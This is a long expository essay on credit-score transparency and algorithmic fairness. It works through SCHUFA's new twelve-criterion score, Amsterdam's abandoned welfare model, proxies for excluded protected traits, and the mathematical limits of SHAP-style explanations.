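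Sources disagree on how many features SCHUFA's old system used. In *So funktioniert der neue Schufa-Score*, Leitz quotes a consumer lawyer, Julia Gerhards, as saying that it used more than 250. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the number at around 100. BIIA, a business information association, describes the new criteria as twelve out of 250 *possible* ones, so SCHUFA may have had about 250 features available and used only around 100 of them.

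SCHUFA's new score has twelve criteria. Each contributes a fixed number of points, and the total is between 100 and 999. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score and says people can calculate it themselves without statistical expertise.

The example in the table below is a tenant who moved ten months ago. She has had a bank account for ten years but never a credit card or a loan. In the past year, she applied for one new current account, and two online shops checked her credit. Nine of the table's rows use SCHUFA's published points. The points for credit lines, new instalment loans and remaining loan terms come from mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*.

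| Criterion | Maximum | Her file | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | Ten years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | No card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 94 | Ten months | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Account and card inquiries in the past year | 117 | One | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past year | 99 | Two | 71 |
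| New instalment loans in the past year | 66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | No loan | 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | 19 | No loan | 9 |
| Property loan | 55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **999** | | **706** |

Scores from 642 to 708 count as "acceptable" and those from 709 to 775 as "good", so she is three points short of "good". According to mobiFlip, about 62% of people are in the top class, which starts at 776, and another 20% are in the "good" class.

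She can also work out what would change her score. If only one shop had checked her credit, she would have 99 points for that criterion instead of 71, and a total of 734. She will gain 35 points when her account application is more than a year old. If she gets a credit card now, she will lose the 24 points she has for not having one. She will also lose 38 points for a second inquiry, unless she applies within 28 days of her other application. Losing both would leave her at 644. After a year the card will bring 23 points, one fewer than SCHUFA gives people with no card.

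Each criterion works like a stepped curve in a generalised additive model. SCHUFA gives 100 points to someone who has just settled a payment default, 135 a year later, 152 after two years, and 264 to someone with no default on record. These points only increase, as a monotonicity constraint would require. The points for bank contracts rise from 0 for a contract less than three months old to 69 after 20 years, but people with no contract get 18, because SCHUFA reasons that they can't overdraw an account they don't have.

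The twelve criteria in SCHUFA's score have almost no interactions in the statistical sense, so the tenant can add up her score one criterion at a time, even though SCHUFA says that "only the interaction of the twelve criteria makes them meaningful". The exception is an unpaid default, for which SCHUFA calculates no score and reports the default instead, regardless of the other eleven criteria.

### The list and the points

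The short list and the additive points both make the score readable, and the order of events in 2026 helps to separate their effects. Before the launch, the public knew the twelve criteria but not the points. Consumer advice centres recommend buying online on invoice because it is the safest way to pay, but doing so had hurt people's old scores. Gerhards, a lawyer who specialised in consumer rights, said it was impossible to tell from the list whether that would change under the new score, as Leitz reports.

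A shop may ask SCHUFA about a customer who wants to pay by invoice. According to SCHUFA's published figures, the customer loses no points for the first such inquiry in a year, 28 for the second, another 31 for the third and the remaining 40 for the fourth. Inquiries within 28 days of each other count as one.

The additive form keeps those answers short. Because the points add up, a few dozen lines are enough for a complete account of the score. If the criteria interacted freely, it might need a line for every combination of values. The values that SCHUFA and mobiFlip give for the twelve criteria allow more than six million combinations, though some are impossible, such as a credit card older than the customer's oldest bank contract. Having only twelve criteria also helps, since an additive score with 250 would be tedious to check, and few people could keep track of which criteria they had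 changed.

The published points also let outsiders check some of SCHUFA's claims. SCHUFA says it has cut the weight of inquiries from 40% in the old bank score to around 20%. The two inquiry criteria are worth at most 117 and 99 points, together 21.6% of 999, which is consistent with that claim.

Some of the arithmetic still requires care because a single event can affect several criteria. If the tenant takes out a seven-year car loan, she loses 9 points for loan status, 61 for the remaining term, and more for having a new loan. Her score is then at most 636, in the lowest class. There are also small rules about dates. SCHUFA explains that someone who has lived at an address for a year and 30 days still gets the points for seven months and moves up only on the next day.

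### Complaints about a readable score

In June 2026 vzbv published an analysis of complaints that consumer advice centres had received between March and May. It covers striking cases that advisers wrote up in detail, so it can't show how common the problems are. Many people reported that their rating had dropped when the new system started, although their finances had not changed, and that they could not find out why.

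Anyone can recalculate the new score, but these people were asking about a difference between two models, and they could read only one of them. The points explain why someone has 695 today, but not why the same file earned a better rating in February, because the old score never came with a points table. Some people who asked SCHUFA received only general information about the procedure, and one got no reply.

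Other complaints concerned the data. One man wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address, which can be worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA would do it only if he paid for and sent an official certificate of residence, and it didn't tell him where the wrong date had come from. He could see from the readable rule how many points the error took off his score, but he still needed a way to get it fixed.

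Most of the remaining complaints were about the rule itself. A man with more than €300,000 in available cash and no debts had a score of 695. The table shows why, since none of the twelve criteria concerns savings or income, but that doesn't make the result sensible. Another man asked what his flat had to do with his finances. SCHUFA answers that, statistically, people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties. A 22-year-old objected that the score treats ordinary facts about being young as risks. According to Biallo (2026), SCHUFA does not use age, but the score does consider how long someone has had a credit card, and no 22-year-old has had one for 15 years.

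People who switch banks to save on fees feel punished for it, and switching can indeed lower their score. A customer whose only bank contract is 20 years old could lose 69 points once SCHUFA stops counting it, and another 35 for the inquiry about the new account. Lenders usually worry that borrowers will exploit a published rule, but vzbv reports that some borrowers now feel forced to plan such decisions around their score.

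These objections criticise this model, but they also support making models readable. People who could once only suspect that moving house had hurt their score can now cite the number of points and demand a reason for it. mobiFlip, for example, argues that the score rewards people for having signed the right contracts in the past, and that tenants miss out on the 55 points that a property loan brings.

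### Other scores behind the published one

On September 30, 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA also offers scores that consumers don't see. Since the summer of 2025, it had sold banks a separate mortgage score with its own method of calculation, without showing the score in its app or publishing the criteria. NDR described the additional ratings as considerably more complex, according to dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*. Some large customers can also buy summary data about a person, such as the number and total size of their loans, from a pool that contains 40 criteria, according to Hesse.

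SCHUFA replied that it had never promised a single score. It wants to reduce about 50 scores to a few, and expects the new score to make up just over 80% of all its scores by the end of 2028. It issues the mortgage score about 300 times a week and the new score about 300,000 times, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Bericht*. SCHUFA says the mortgage score is also easy to understand, and that it will publish all the criteria once the score becomes relevant to consumers. People can look up the records behind the summary data at any time, and SCHUFA says it doesn't know how banks use them.

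The reply is fair about the numbers, though a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take out, so each of those 300 weekly scores may matter more than a phone company's check. The reply is weaker on the promise, because, as Hampel and Heck point out in *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt*, the March press release opened with "ein Score" ("one score"). SCHUFA has also advertised that individuals and companies now see the same score.

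Even without the mortgage score, a customer who can recalculate all 706 of her points may not be able to follow a bank's decision, because the bank combines the score with other facts, such as her income, in its own model. She then has transparency of reasoning about the score but, at best, transparency of inputs about the loan. Some of SCHUFA's large customers also buy extra data for their own models, which suggests that they expect to predict better with it than with the twelve criteria alone.

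A company may want to keep a readable model private. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), by Chudi Zhong, Panyu Chen and Cynthia Rudin, treats this as a legitimate aim and looks for a way to keep the whole rule secret while giving each person a reason that is completely true of the model. But every true reason reveals part of the rule. If a bank using model B tells an applicant that it refuses everyone without savings, she learns four of the eight rows in its table. If she also lacks a steady income, the bank could instead tell her that it refuses everyone who lacks both, which is equally true but reveals only two rows. The paper's method chooses true explanations that together reveal as little of the rule as possible.

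This protects the company from competitors who want to copy its model, but it gives the applicant less information than SCHUFA's table does. In the example, she would not learn that savings alone would not get her approved. Even a model simple enough for people to read has to be made available to them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do nearly everything that both sides recommend. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw unusual access to the project, and they published their investigation in June 2025.

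Amsterdam's Smart Check used 15 characteristics, compared with 315 in Rotterdam's model, and left out sex and nationality. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of generalised additive model that learns a curve for each characteristic from many small decision trees, so staff could see how each characteristic affected the result. The city also tested the model for bias before using it.

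In the tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The city then changed how much weight each past case had in training, which largely closed the gap on the old records. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than the case workers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned it later that year.

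A reader could not have learned from the 15 curves whom the model would treat unfairly, because that depended on how the characteristics were distributed among the applicants. The staff found out by comparing the model's errors across groups. To do this, they needed the applicants' sex and nationality, which they had kept out of the model.

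## Does leaving out a feature keep its information out?

Amsterdam kept applicants' sex out of Smart Check, but in the live pilot the model still wrongly flagged women more often than men. Critics of input control explain such results by saying that the permitted features carried the excluded information. A permitted feature that does this, alone or in combination with others, is called a *proxy*. Almost any list of useful features contains proxies. It is harder to establish whether a model uses them, and groups can fare differently even when it doesn't.

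### How permitted features add up

Suppose half of a bank's applicants are men and half are women, and one permitted feature points to an applicant's sex correctly 80% of the time. Someone who guesses from that feature alone will be wrong about one person in five. With three such features, the guesser can take a majority vote, which is right if all three features are right or if exactly two are:

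0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the vote is right 89.6% of the time, or 94.2% with five such features. This vote doesn't have to be programmed into a model. A weighted sum of features is already a kind of vote, and training will tend to find suitable weights if a person's sex helps to predict the outcome.

These figures assume that the features make their mistakes independently. Three features that are always wrong about the same people are no better than one. But features can also reveal more together than you would expect from each one alone. For example, every woman in the bank's records might have either both a car loan and a store card or neither, while every man has exactly one of the two. If half of each sex has a car loan and half has a store card, neither fact alone helps predict an applicant's sex, but the two together always reveal it. An auditor who checked each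 feature separately for a correlation with sex would find none.

### Could infer, does infer, treats groups differently

An auditor may find any of three things about a model that never receives applicants' sex, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

The features may be enough to work out an applicant's sex. The auditor can test this without using the bank's model, by training a second model to predict sex from the same features.

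The bank's model may rely on sex. Suppose the list includes a magazine subscription that is relevant to repayment only because it indicates the subscriber's sex. The model is in effect using sex if training gives the subscription 8 points, but if training gives it none, the information was available and does not affect the score.

Finally, the decisions may differ between men and women. In the additive loan formula, each $1,000 of monthly income adds 10 points. If male applicants earn an average of $4,000 a month and female applicants $3,000, income alone gives the men 10 more points on average, even though the formula treats everyone's income the same way.

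A gap between groups therefore doesn't prove that a model has inferred anything. Inference also doesn't always widen a gap, because a model with information about a person's group can correct for a feature that misrepresents that group, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of biased recommendation letters.

### A simulated mortgage lender

Excluded traits are easy to recover, at least in mortgage records. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the law professor Gillis built a hypothetical lender from 1990 mortgage applications. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected unusually rich data on these applications, with more than 40 facts about each applicant. The records include lenders' decisions but not later defaults, so Gillis simulated the defaults by fitting a model of the approval decisions, scaling its results to match published default rates, and drawing an outcome for each applicant.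 Gillis then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants and used it to predict the default risk of 2,000 others. The lender would charge riskier borrowers more.

Gillis removed a protected characteristic from the records and tried to predict it from everything else. Gillis measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The AUC was 0.90 for marital status and 0.84 for whether the applicant was older than the local median. Most of the 40 facts are of the kind lenders have always used. Gillis expects lenders with data on people's shopping or phones to predict protected characteristics even more accurately.

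The random forest used to set prices predicted a higher median risk for minority applicants than for white applicants, even though race was not one of its inputs. When Gillis also removed the ten features most strongly correlated with race, the gap narrowed but did not close. Some of the narrowing was unrelated to race, because a model with fewer features has less information to distinguish between people, so its predictions become more similar for everyone.

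The experiment also casts doubt on people's ability to spot proxies. Gillis found that ordinary mortgage facts predicted whether a borrower was Black better than the zip code did at nearly every cut-off, even though lenders and regulators treat the zip code as the classic proxy for race. (The printed AUCs, 0.79 for the mortgage facts and 0.86 for zip codes, contradict this finding and appear to be swapped.) Removing the zip code would also remove legitimate information, such as how house prices move in an area.

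Gillis's last variant is the closest to what advocates mean by input control. It limited the lender to a small approved set of features, including income, debt-to-income ratio and loan characteristics. The predictions again bunched together and became less accurate. Gillis worries most about the people such a list leaves out. In 2010, 11% of American adults had no credit record and another 8.3% had one that a common scoring model could not score. Years of rent paid on time might show that they are reliable, but a model restricted to traditional features cannot use that history. An advocate can fairly answer that rent should be added to the list, but this means the list needs regular revision and evidence about what it is missing.

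These simulations show that the features could reveal protected traits and that predictions differ by group, but they can't show that the forest reconstructed race and used it. Gillis left race and ethnicity out of the model that generated the defaults, so in the simulated data a borrower's race adds nothing to the risk once the other facts are known, and inferring it would have done little to improve the forest's predictions. The gap between groups may simply reflect differences in income, debt and credit history.

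Gillis recognizes that an excluded trait can predict an outcome for different reasons. Sometimes the trait is only a stand-in. Race may predict default because it is correlated with wealth, which the lender can't observe. A model without race will then use other signs of wealth, and better data on wealth would make race less useful. In other cases the trait matters directly. An older borrower is more likely to die before repaying a long loan. A lender that had promised to ignore age could infer much of it from purchase histories, so more data makes the problem worse. The danger from proxies therefore depends on which trait the designers exclude and why it predicts the outcome.

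### Flexibility or inference

Real mortgage data help to separate these effects. In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on American mortgages with traditional models and with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the newer technology. The researchers considered two explanations: the new model might work out, or "triangulate", the borrower's race from the permitted features, or it might just fit the relationship between those features and default more flexibly.

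An example shows how flexibility alone can hurt a group. Suppose the true default risk is 12% for borrowers with a monthly income of 2, 4% for those with 4, and 2% for those with 6. The best straight line predicts 11%, 6% and 1%. A model that can fit a curve will predict 12%, 4% and 2%. Switching to the curve raises the predicted risk of the poorest borrowers and lowers that of the middle group. If one racial group has more people with the lowest income and another has more with the middle income, the first loses and the second gains, although income is the only feature and the model does not infer anyone's race.

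To divide the change between the two explanations, one can first add each borrower's race to the old model's inputs and then switch to the new technology, or take these steps in the opposite order. The split depends on the order, much as it does with Shapley values. In their VoxEU column, the researchers say that the order did not change their qualitative results. They concluded that greater flexibility accounted for most of the increase in disparity, and triangulation for much less.

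Machine learning caused interest rates to diverge between groups, but it also helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages. With a more accurate model, a lender can offer a loan at a high interest rate to someone it would have rejected using a cruder model.

According to this finding, hidden proxies for race explain some of the disparities, as critics claim, but only the smaller part. The larger part comes from how the model combines its features. The finding also gives little support to advocates of input control, because neither removing race nor searching for its proxies would have prevented that larger part.

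### One image, a few vital signs, an anonymous résumé

A single permitted input can reveal an excluded feature if it is detailed enough. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' recorded race from medical images alone. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and it was 0.81 for mammograms. Body-mass index and breast density did not account for these results. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, hardly better than guessing, and breast density gave 0.61. The networks could also predict race from images of different parts of the body and from filtered images, so cropping or blurring is unlikely to remove the information.

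Other images may reveal less about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart-ultrasound videos, even at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well across institutions. The models seemed to rely on characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the data. Such a model still gets information about race, but the link between those characteristics and race might not hold at a hospital with different patients.

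Inputs other than images can also reveal a feature that was left out. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from the values of vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. A hospital would consider this short list of inputs entirely acceptable.

In the studies of race and medical data, the researchers trained the models specifically to predict demographic traits. A network trained to detect pneumonia has a different task and may not need information about race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined networks trained to find disease. They warned that being able to predict race from a network's internal activity doesn't establish that the network uses it. Some of the differences in error rates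 between groups disappeared when they corrected for the groups' differences in age and disease prevalence.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found stronger evidence that models use demographic information. Diagnostic models whose internal activity contained more of it tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Correcting for this information closed the gaps on data like the training data, but often not at new hospitals. The association gives hospitals a good reason to check their models, though it doesn't prove that any one model uses the information.

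Text can also reveal information that has been left out. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked language models which job applicants to interview. When they added realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points between otherwise comparable candidates. Removing names did not solve the problem, because the models could infer race or sex from cues such as the college a candidate had attended.

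A college name carries other information about a candidate too, so changing it can't by itself show that race was responsible. In a further test, Karvonen and Marks found patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them while the models were running. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. If the models had been responding only to the college's reputation, neutralising the pattern for race should have made little difference. The drop is therefore evidence that the models used what they had inferred. Neither a list of inputs nor an accurate prediction of race could provide that evidence.

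### What a short list still guarantees

Excluding a protected characteristic still prevents a model from using it directly, so Gillis goes too far in calling exclusion "a meaningless façade of neutrality". Exclusion matters most to people who are unusual for their group. If a lender's records make a 70-year-old look 40, a model without age will treat her as 40, while a model with age would not. Exclusion would be pointless only if the other features revealed the trait almost perfectly, and an AUC of 0.84 for predicting age is well short of that.

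Input control also limits how differently a model can treat two groups, even if nobody can read the model. Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of men and 40% of women. Someone who guesses that every approved applicant is a man and every refused applicant is a woman will be right about 70% of the men and 60% of the women, or 65% of all applicants if the groups are the same size. Because the decisions depend only on the features, this 30-point gap is possible only if sex can be guessed from the features with at least 65% accuracy. In general, if the best possible guess from the features is right with probability *A*, the approval rates of two equally large groups can't differ by more than 2*A* − 1.

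The table applies this to majority votes of independent features:

| Number of features | Each right 60% of the time: best guess | Largest possible gap | Each right 80% of the time: best guess | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 20.0 points | 80.0% | 60.0 points |
| 3 | 64.8% | 29.6 points | 89.6% | 79.2 points |
| 5 | 68.3% | 36.5 points | 94.2% | 88.4 points |

A short list of weak proxies leaks much less information than a long list or a list of strong ones. It would take about sixty independent weaker features to reveal as much as five stronger ones. The limits are high, however, and a gap of 29.6 points would still be enormous. They also depend on the estimate of *A*, so an auditor who overlooks a pattern like the one with the car loan and the store card will set the limit too low. A short list helps here too, because the auditor can search every combination.

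Some proxies are worth keeping. Income is correlated with sex in many populations, but it also bears on whether someone can repay. Gillis points out that most of the features lenders have traditionally used are correlated with some protected characteristic, so a rule against all correlated features would leave them with very few to use. The bank can easily drop the magazine subscription, but with income it has to decide how much of a gap to accept in return for a better prediction, which it can't determine from the list of features.

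### Measuring indirect influence

An auditor who knows the applicants' sex can measure how much of that information reaches the score through a permitted feature. In the loan example, men earn 4 on average and women 3, and with equal numbers of each the overall average is 3.5. The auditor raises every woman's income by 0.5 and lowers every man's by 0.5, which gives the two groups the same average and keeps everyone's position within their group. The auditor then runs the altered files through the model. The woman the bank refused now scores 50 instead of 45 and gets her loan. Across all applicants, the 10-point gap that came from income disappears.

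Adler, Falk and colleagues developed a fuller version in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016). They alter the other features until they no longer predict the trait under study, then measure how much accuracy the model loses on the altered data. The method needs only query access. But equalising the features one at a time can miss combinations that predict the trait, and in the example of the car loan and the store card it would change nothing.

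These methods measure influence but don't show whether it is justified. The 10 points that men gain from income may fairly reflect a better ability to repay, or income may count for more than it should. Gillis describes an "input accountability test" that Bartlett and colleagues propose for telling such cases apart. The test splits each feature into a part that predicts the target, such as creditworthiness, and a part that doesn't. If the second part is correlated with a protected characteristic, the lender must drop the feature. Gillis doubts that even traditional credit features would pass. If they failed, lenders might have to charge everyone the same price.

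### Testing the outcomes

Gillis proposes that regulators examine the prices instead of restricting the inputs. The lender chooses its features and its model. The regulator then applies the finished model to a set of hypothetical borrowers, which it can keep secret so that the lender can't prepare for them, and decides whether the price differences between groups amount to discrimination. This can happen before any real customer gets a price, which was impossible when loan officers set the terms case by case.

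Gillis suggests two questions but sets no pass mark. One question is whether the model treats people in similar situations alike. Suppose men average 60 points and women 52, but the gap is only 3 points among people with the same income, debts and defaults. Differences in those three factors then explain 5 of the 8 points, and the regulator has to judge the other 3. The New York regulator used much the same approach when it investigated the Apple Card.

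The answer depends on which facts count as making people similar. If the regulator adds length of credit history, the last 3 points may disappear too, and if it adds everything that predicts default, no gap will ever look improper. Someone still has to write a list of acceptable features. Gillis accepts this but notes that the list now limits which features the regulator uses to compare people, rather than which features the model can use. A lender could use rent payments to find reliable borrowers even if rent wasn't on the regulator's list, as long as the resulting prices were fair.

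The other question is whether a new model makes disparities larger or smaller than the method it replaces. The lender Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one and reported the results to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Upstart ran this comparison itself, and a regulator with its own test borrowers would have better evidence. Comparing a new model with an old method is also a weak test if that method was very unequal, so Gillis suggests making the baseline stricter over time.

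### What lenders do

American lenders already combine checks on inputs with checks on outcomes. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. They recruited people partly through their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of which practices exist than of how common each one is.

Staff usually review the features first, asking whether each one has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness and whether it is highly correlated with a protected characteristic. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists, with red features banned and yellow ones needing further analysis. The riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, then have their outcomes tested. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a bank approves 45%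 of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75.

To test whether their models rely on proxies for race, lenders need to know their customers' race, which they are often reluctant to ask about. Many therefore estimate it from surnames and addresses, which are themselves proxies, using a method the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described in a white paper.

When a test reveals a disparity, most of the lenders in the study look for a model with a smaller one by removing one feature at a time and retraining. This often achieves little because the remaining features can still reveal the trait. If five independent features each reveal a trait 80% of the time, removing one only reduces the accuracy of the best guess by majority vote from 94.2% to 89.6%. One engineer called removing features one at a time "old school" and said it no longer works. A few firms instead build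 thousands of candidate models and, among those that perform within 1 or 2% of the best, choose the one with the smallest disparity.

Many lenders also keep information about race away from the people who build the models, for fear of seeming to use it. An engineer described colleagues who had to change a model after a bad test result but weren't allowed to see the result. One institution lets its modellers use an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because someone who tested 150 versions of a model could work out the demographic information from the estimates.

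Even when the search finds a less unequal model, the fair lending staff can only recommend it. Executives may keep the original, and some modelling teams refuse to give up any accuracy. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Interviewees said regular examinations by regulators did more than lawsuits to keep the work going. One said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The interviews took place before the bureau's 2026 rule change on disparate impact.

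## Do explanations report what the model computed?

A bank can use an opaque model and still give reasons for every loan refusal, because standard programs can generate reasons for any model. If those reasons are *faithful*, meaning they correctly describe what the model computed, they could provide the transparency of reasoning that a list of inputs lacks. Most attribution methods are faithful in a narrow sense, since they calculate their scores from the model's outputs with a fixed formula. Readers misuse the scores when they infer something the formula doesn't measure, such as whether a raise would help an applicant get a loan.

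### What "+10 for income" means

Suppose a bank scores people on monthly income alone, and equal numbers of applicants earn each of five amounts. It might use either of these models:

| Monthly income (thousands of dollars) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 50 |
| Model Q | 55 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 |

A man who earns 3 scores 60 under both models. SHAP divides the difference between his score and the average score among the features. Income is the only feature, so it gets the whole difference, and his explanation is "income: +10" under either model. He will probably conclude that earning more would raise his score, but a raise to 4 would add 5 points under model P and subtract 20 under model Q. The bank already uses a single familiar input, so using fewer inputs can't fix this. A guarantee that a higher income never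 lowers a score would fix it, because it rules out model Q.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem extends to every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output over some baseline. A linear method gives each feature the number it would get if it were the model's only feature, provided the model has no interactions between features. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

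The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the person's value, and some of the baseline cases lie outside the range the person is asking about. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way within that range while following a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Given both assumptions, one can pick any behaviour near the case and any attribution, and some model of that type will have both. Someone who sees only the attribution then can't tell a rising score from a falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any test that uses nothing else:

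specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the test is meant to detect falling scores, its sensitivity is the chance that it detects a falling score, and its specificity is the chance that it correctly identifies a rising one, both in the worst case. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, and no method of interpreting the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off between the two than guessing.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, which leaves open how often attributions mislead people about ordinary models. To study averages, Bilodeau and colleagues took a very simple family, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Take *n* = 2 and a case at *x* = 1, and suppose that the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75. The attribution is then 0.25*a* − 1, while the slope at the case is 2*a* − 1. Whenever *a* lies between 0.5 and 4, the attribution is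 negative although a higher *x* would raise the output. This happens about 31% of the time, in line with their result that the sign is wrong for between a quarter and a half of such models. (As printed, the result needs a further condition on the baseline. If every baseline value were about 0.87, the squares would still average 0.75, but the signs would differ only about 1% of the time.)

Further experiments used real networks, ten trained on each of eight datasets. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the plain slope sometimes did much better on the five datasets with named features, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

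One way to test whether a model depends on particular features is to run it on many altered cases and check whether its output changes. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, roughly 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing a short list takes far fewer.

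### How many rules an explanation excludes

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation narrows down the rule a model could be using. They start with all the functions of some type that give the observed output for this person, then remove those that would have come with a different explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

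By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general, and counterfactuals are uninformative about differentiable functions. Both can become informative if the bank adds information, such as a guarantee that its trees are shallow or that its score can't change faster than a certain rate. Some explanations also become informative if they hold for a whole region around the applicant, not just for her exact file.

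Günther and colleagues call current explanations "meaningless" without such additions, which seems too strong. If a bank truthfully tells a woman that she would have got the loan with $500 more income a month, it rules out every model that would still have refused her, and she can act on that. The explanation fails their test because the remaining models are as varied as before, which matters a great deal to an auditor trying to learn the rule but much less to the borrower.

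### Credit for savings that made no difference

An attribution can also give credit to a fact that had no effect on the person's score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a two-feature model that can be restated as a loan decision. Suppose a bank gives 60 points to anyone with a steady income, whether or not they have savings. People without a steady income get 80 if they have savings and 0 if they don't. An applicant with both scores 60, and would still score 60 without her savings.

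If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 50. It is 60 among people with a steady income and 70 among people with savings. Adding the applicant's income first raises the expected score from 50 to 60, and adding it after her savings lowers it from 70 to 60, so the average contribution of her income is 0. Adding her savings first raises the expected score from 50 to 70, and adding them after her income changes nothing, so their average contribution is 10. SHAP therefore attributes all 10 points by which her score exceeds the average to her savings, although her income alone determined her score.

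This bank's rule is odd because a steady income lowers the score of anyone with savings. When there are only two yes/no features and all four combinations are equally common, such a misranking is possible only if the same feature helps one applicant and hurts another. With more features, it can happen in more ways.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, counted such cases by computing exact Shapley values for all 65,536 rules that use four yes/no features. They looked for the smallest sets of a person's facts that guarantee the outcome whatever the other facts are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets and otherwise irrelevant. For 61.72% of the rules, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case. For 11.9%, a relevant feature got a value of zero in at least one case. *A Refutation of Shapley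 Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the misranking can occur with any number of yes/no features.

The 61.72% figure overstates how common the problem is, because it counts a rule even if only one of its 16 possible cases goes wrong. Across all 1,048,576 cases there were 105,184 misrankings, or about one for every ten cases. Most of the rules are also unlike any a bank would use. But Huang and Marques-Silva found the same fault in 3.1% to 59.4% of cases in six small decision trees trained on public benchmarks. Those benchmarks are mostly artificial logic problems, so lending models may do better or worse. The SHAP software adds more error because it estimates the values. For these trees, it ranked the features in the same order as the exact calculation in only 3.53% of 3,200 cases.

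Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the value it divides among the features. A group of facts is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the loan example, a steady income guarantees a score of 60 and savings alone do not, so income gets 1 and savings get 0, as they should. Irrelevant features always get 0 under this definition.

They compared their software, nuSHAP, with SHAP on eleven datasets, measuring how much the two rankings overlapped at the top. They concluded that there is "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of flowers with four features, about 0.7 on one with six, and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. The two definitions may therefore differ most when a model has many inputs, though the types of model also varied.

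The repair has drawbacks. The corrected values can't be negative, so they don't show an applicant whether a fact helped or hurt her. For complex models, nuSHAP also checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so it would miss an exception outside the sample. SHAP's defenders can also reply that its 10 points for savings correctly measure something else. They measure how much her savings change the expected score, averaged over the orders in which someone might learn her facts, though few applicants would guess this.

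### Two correct explanations that disagree

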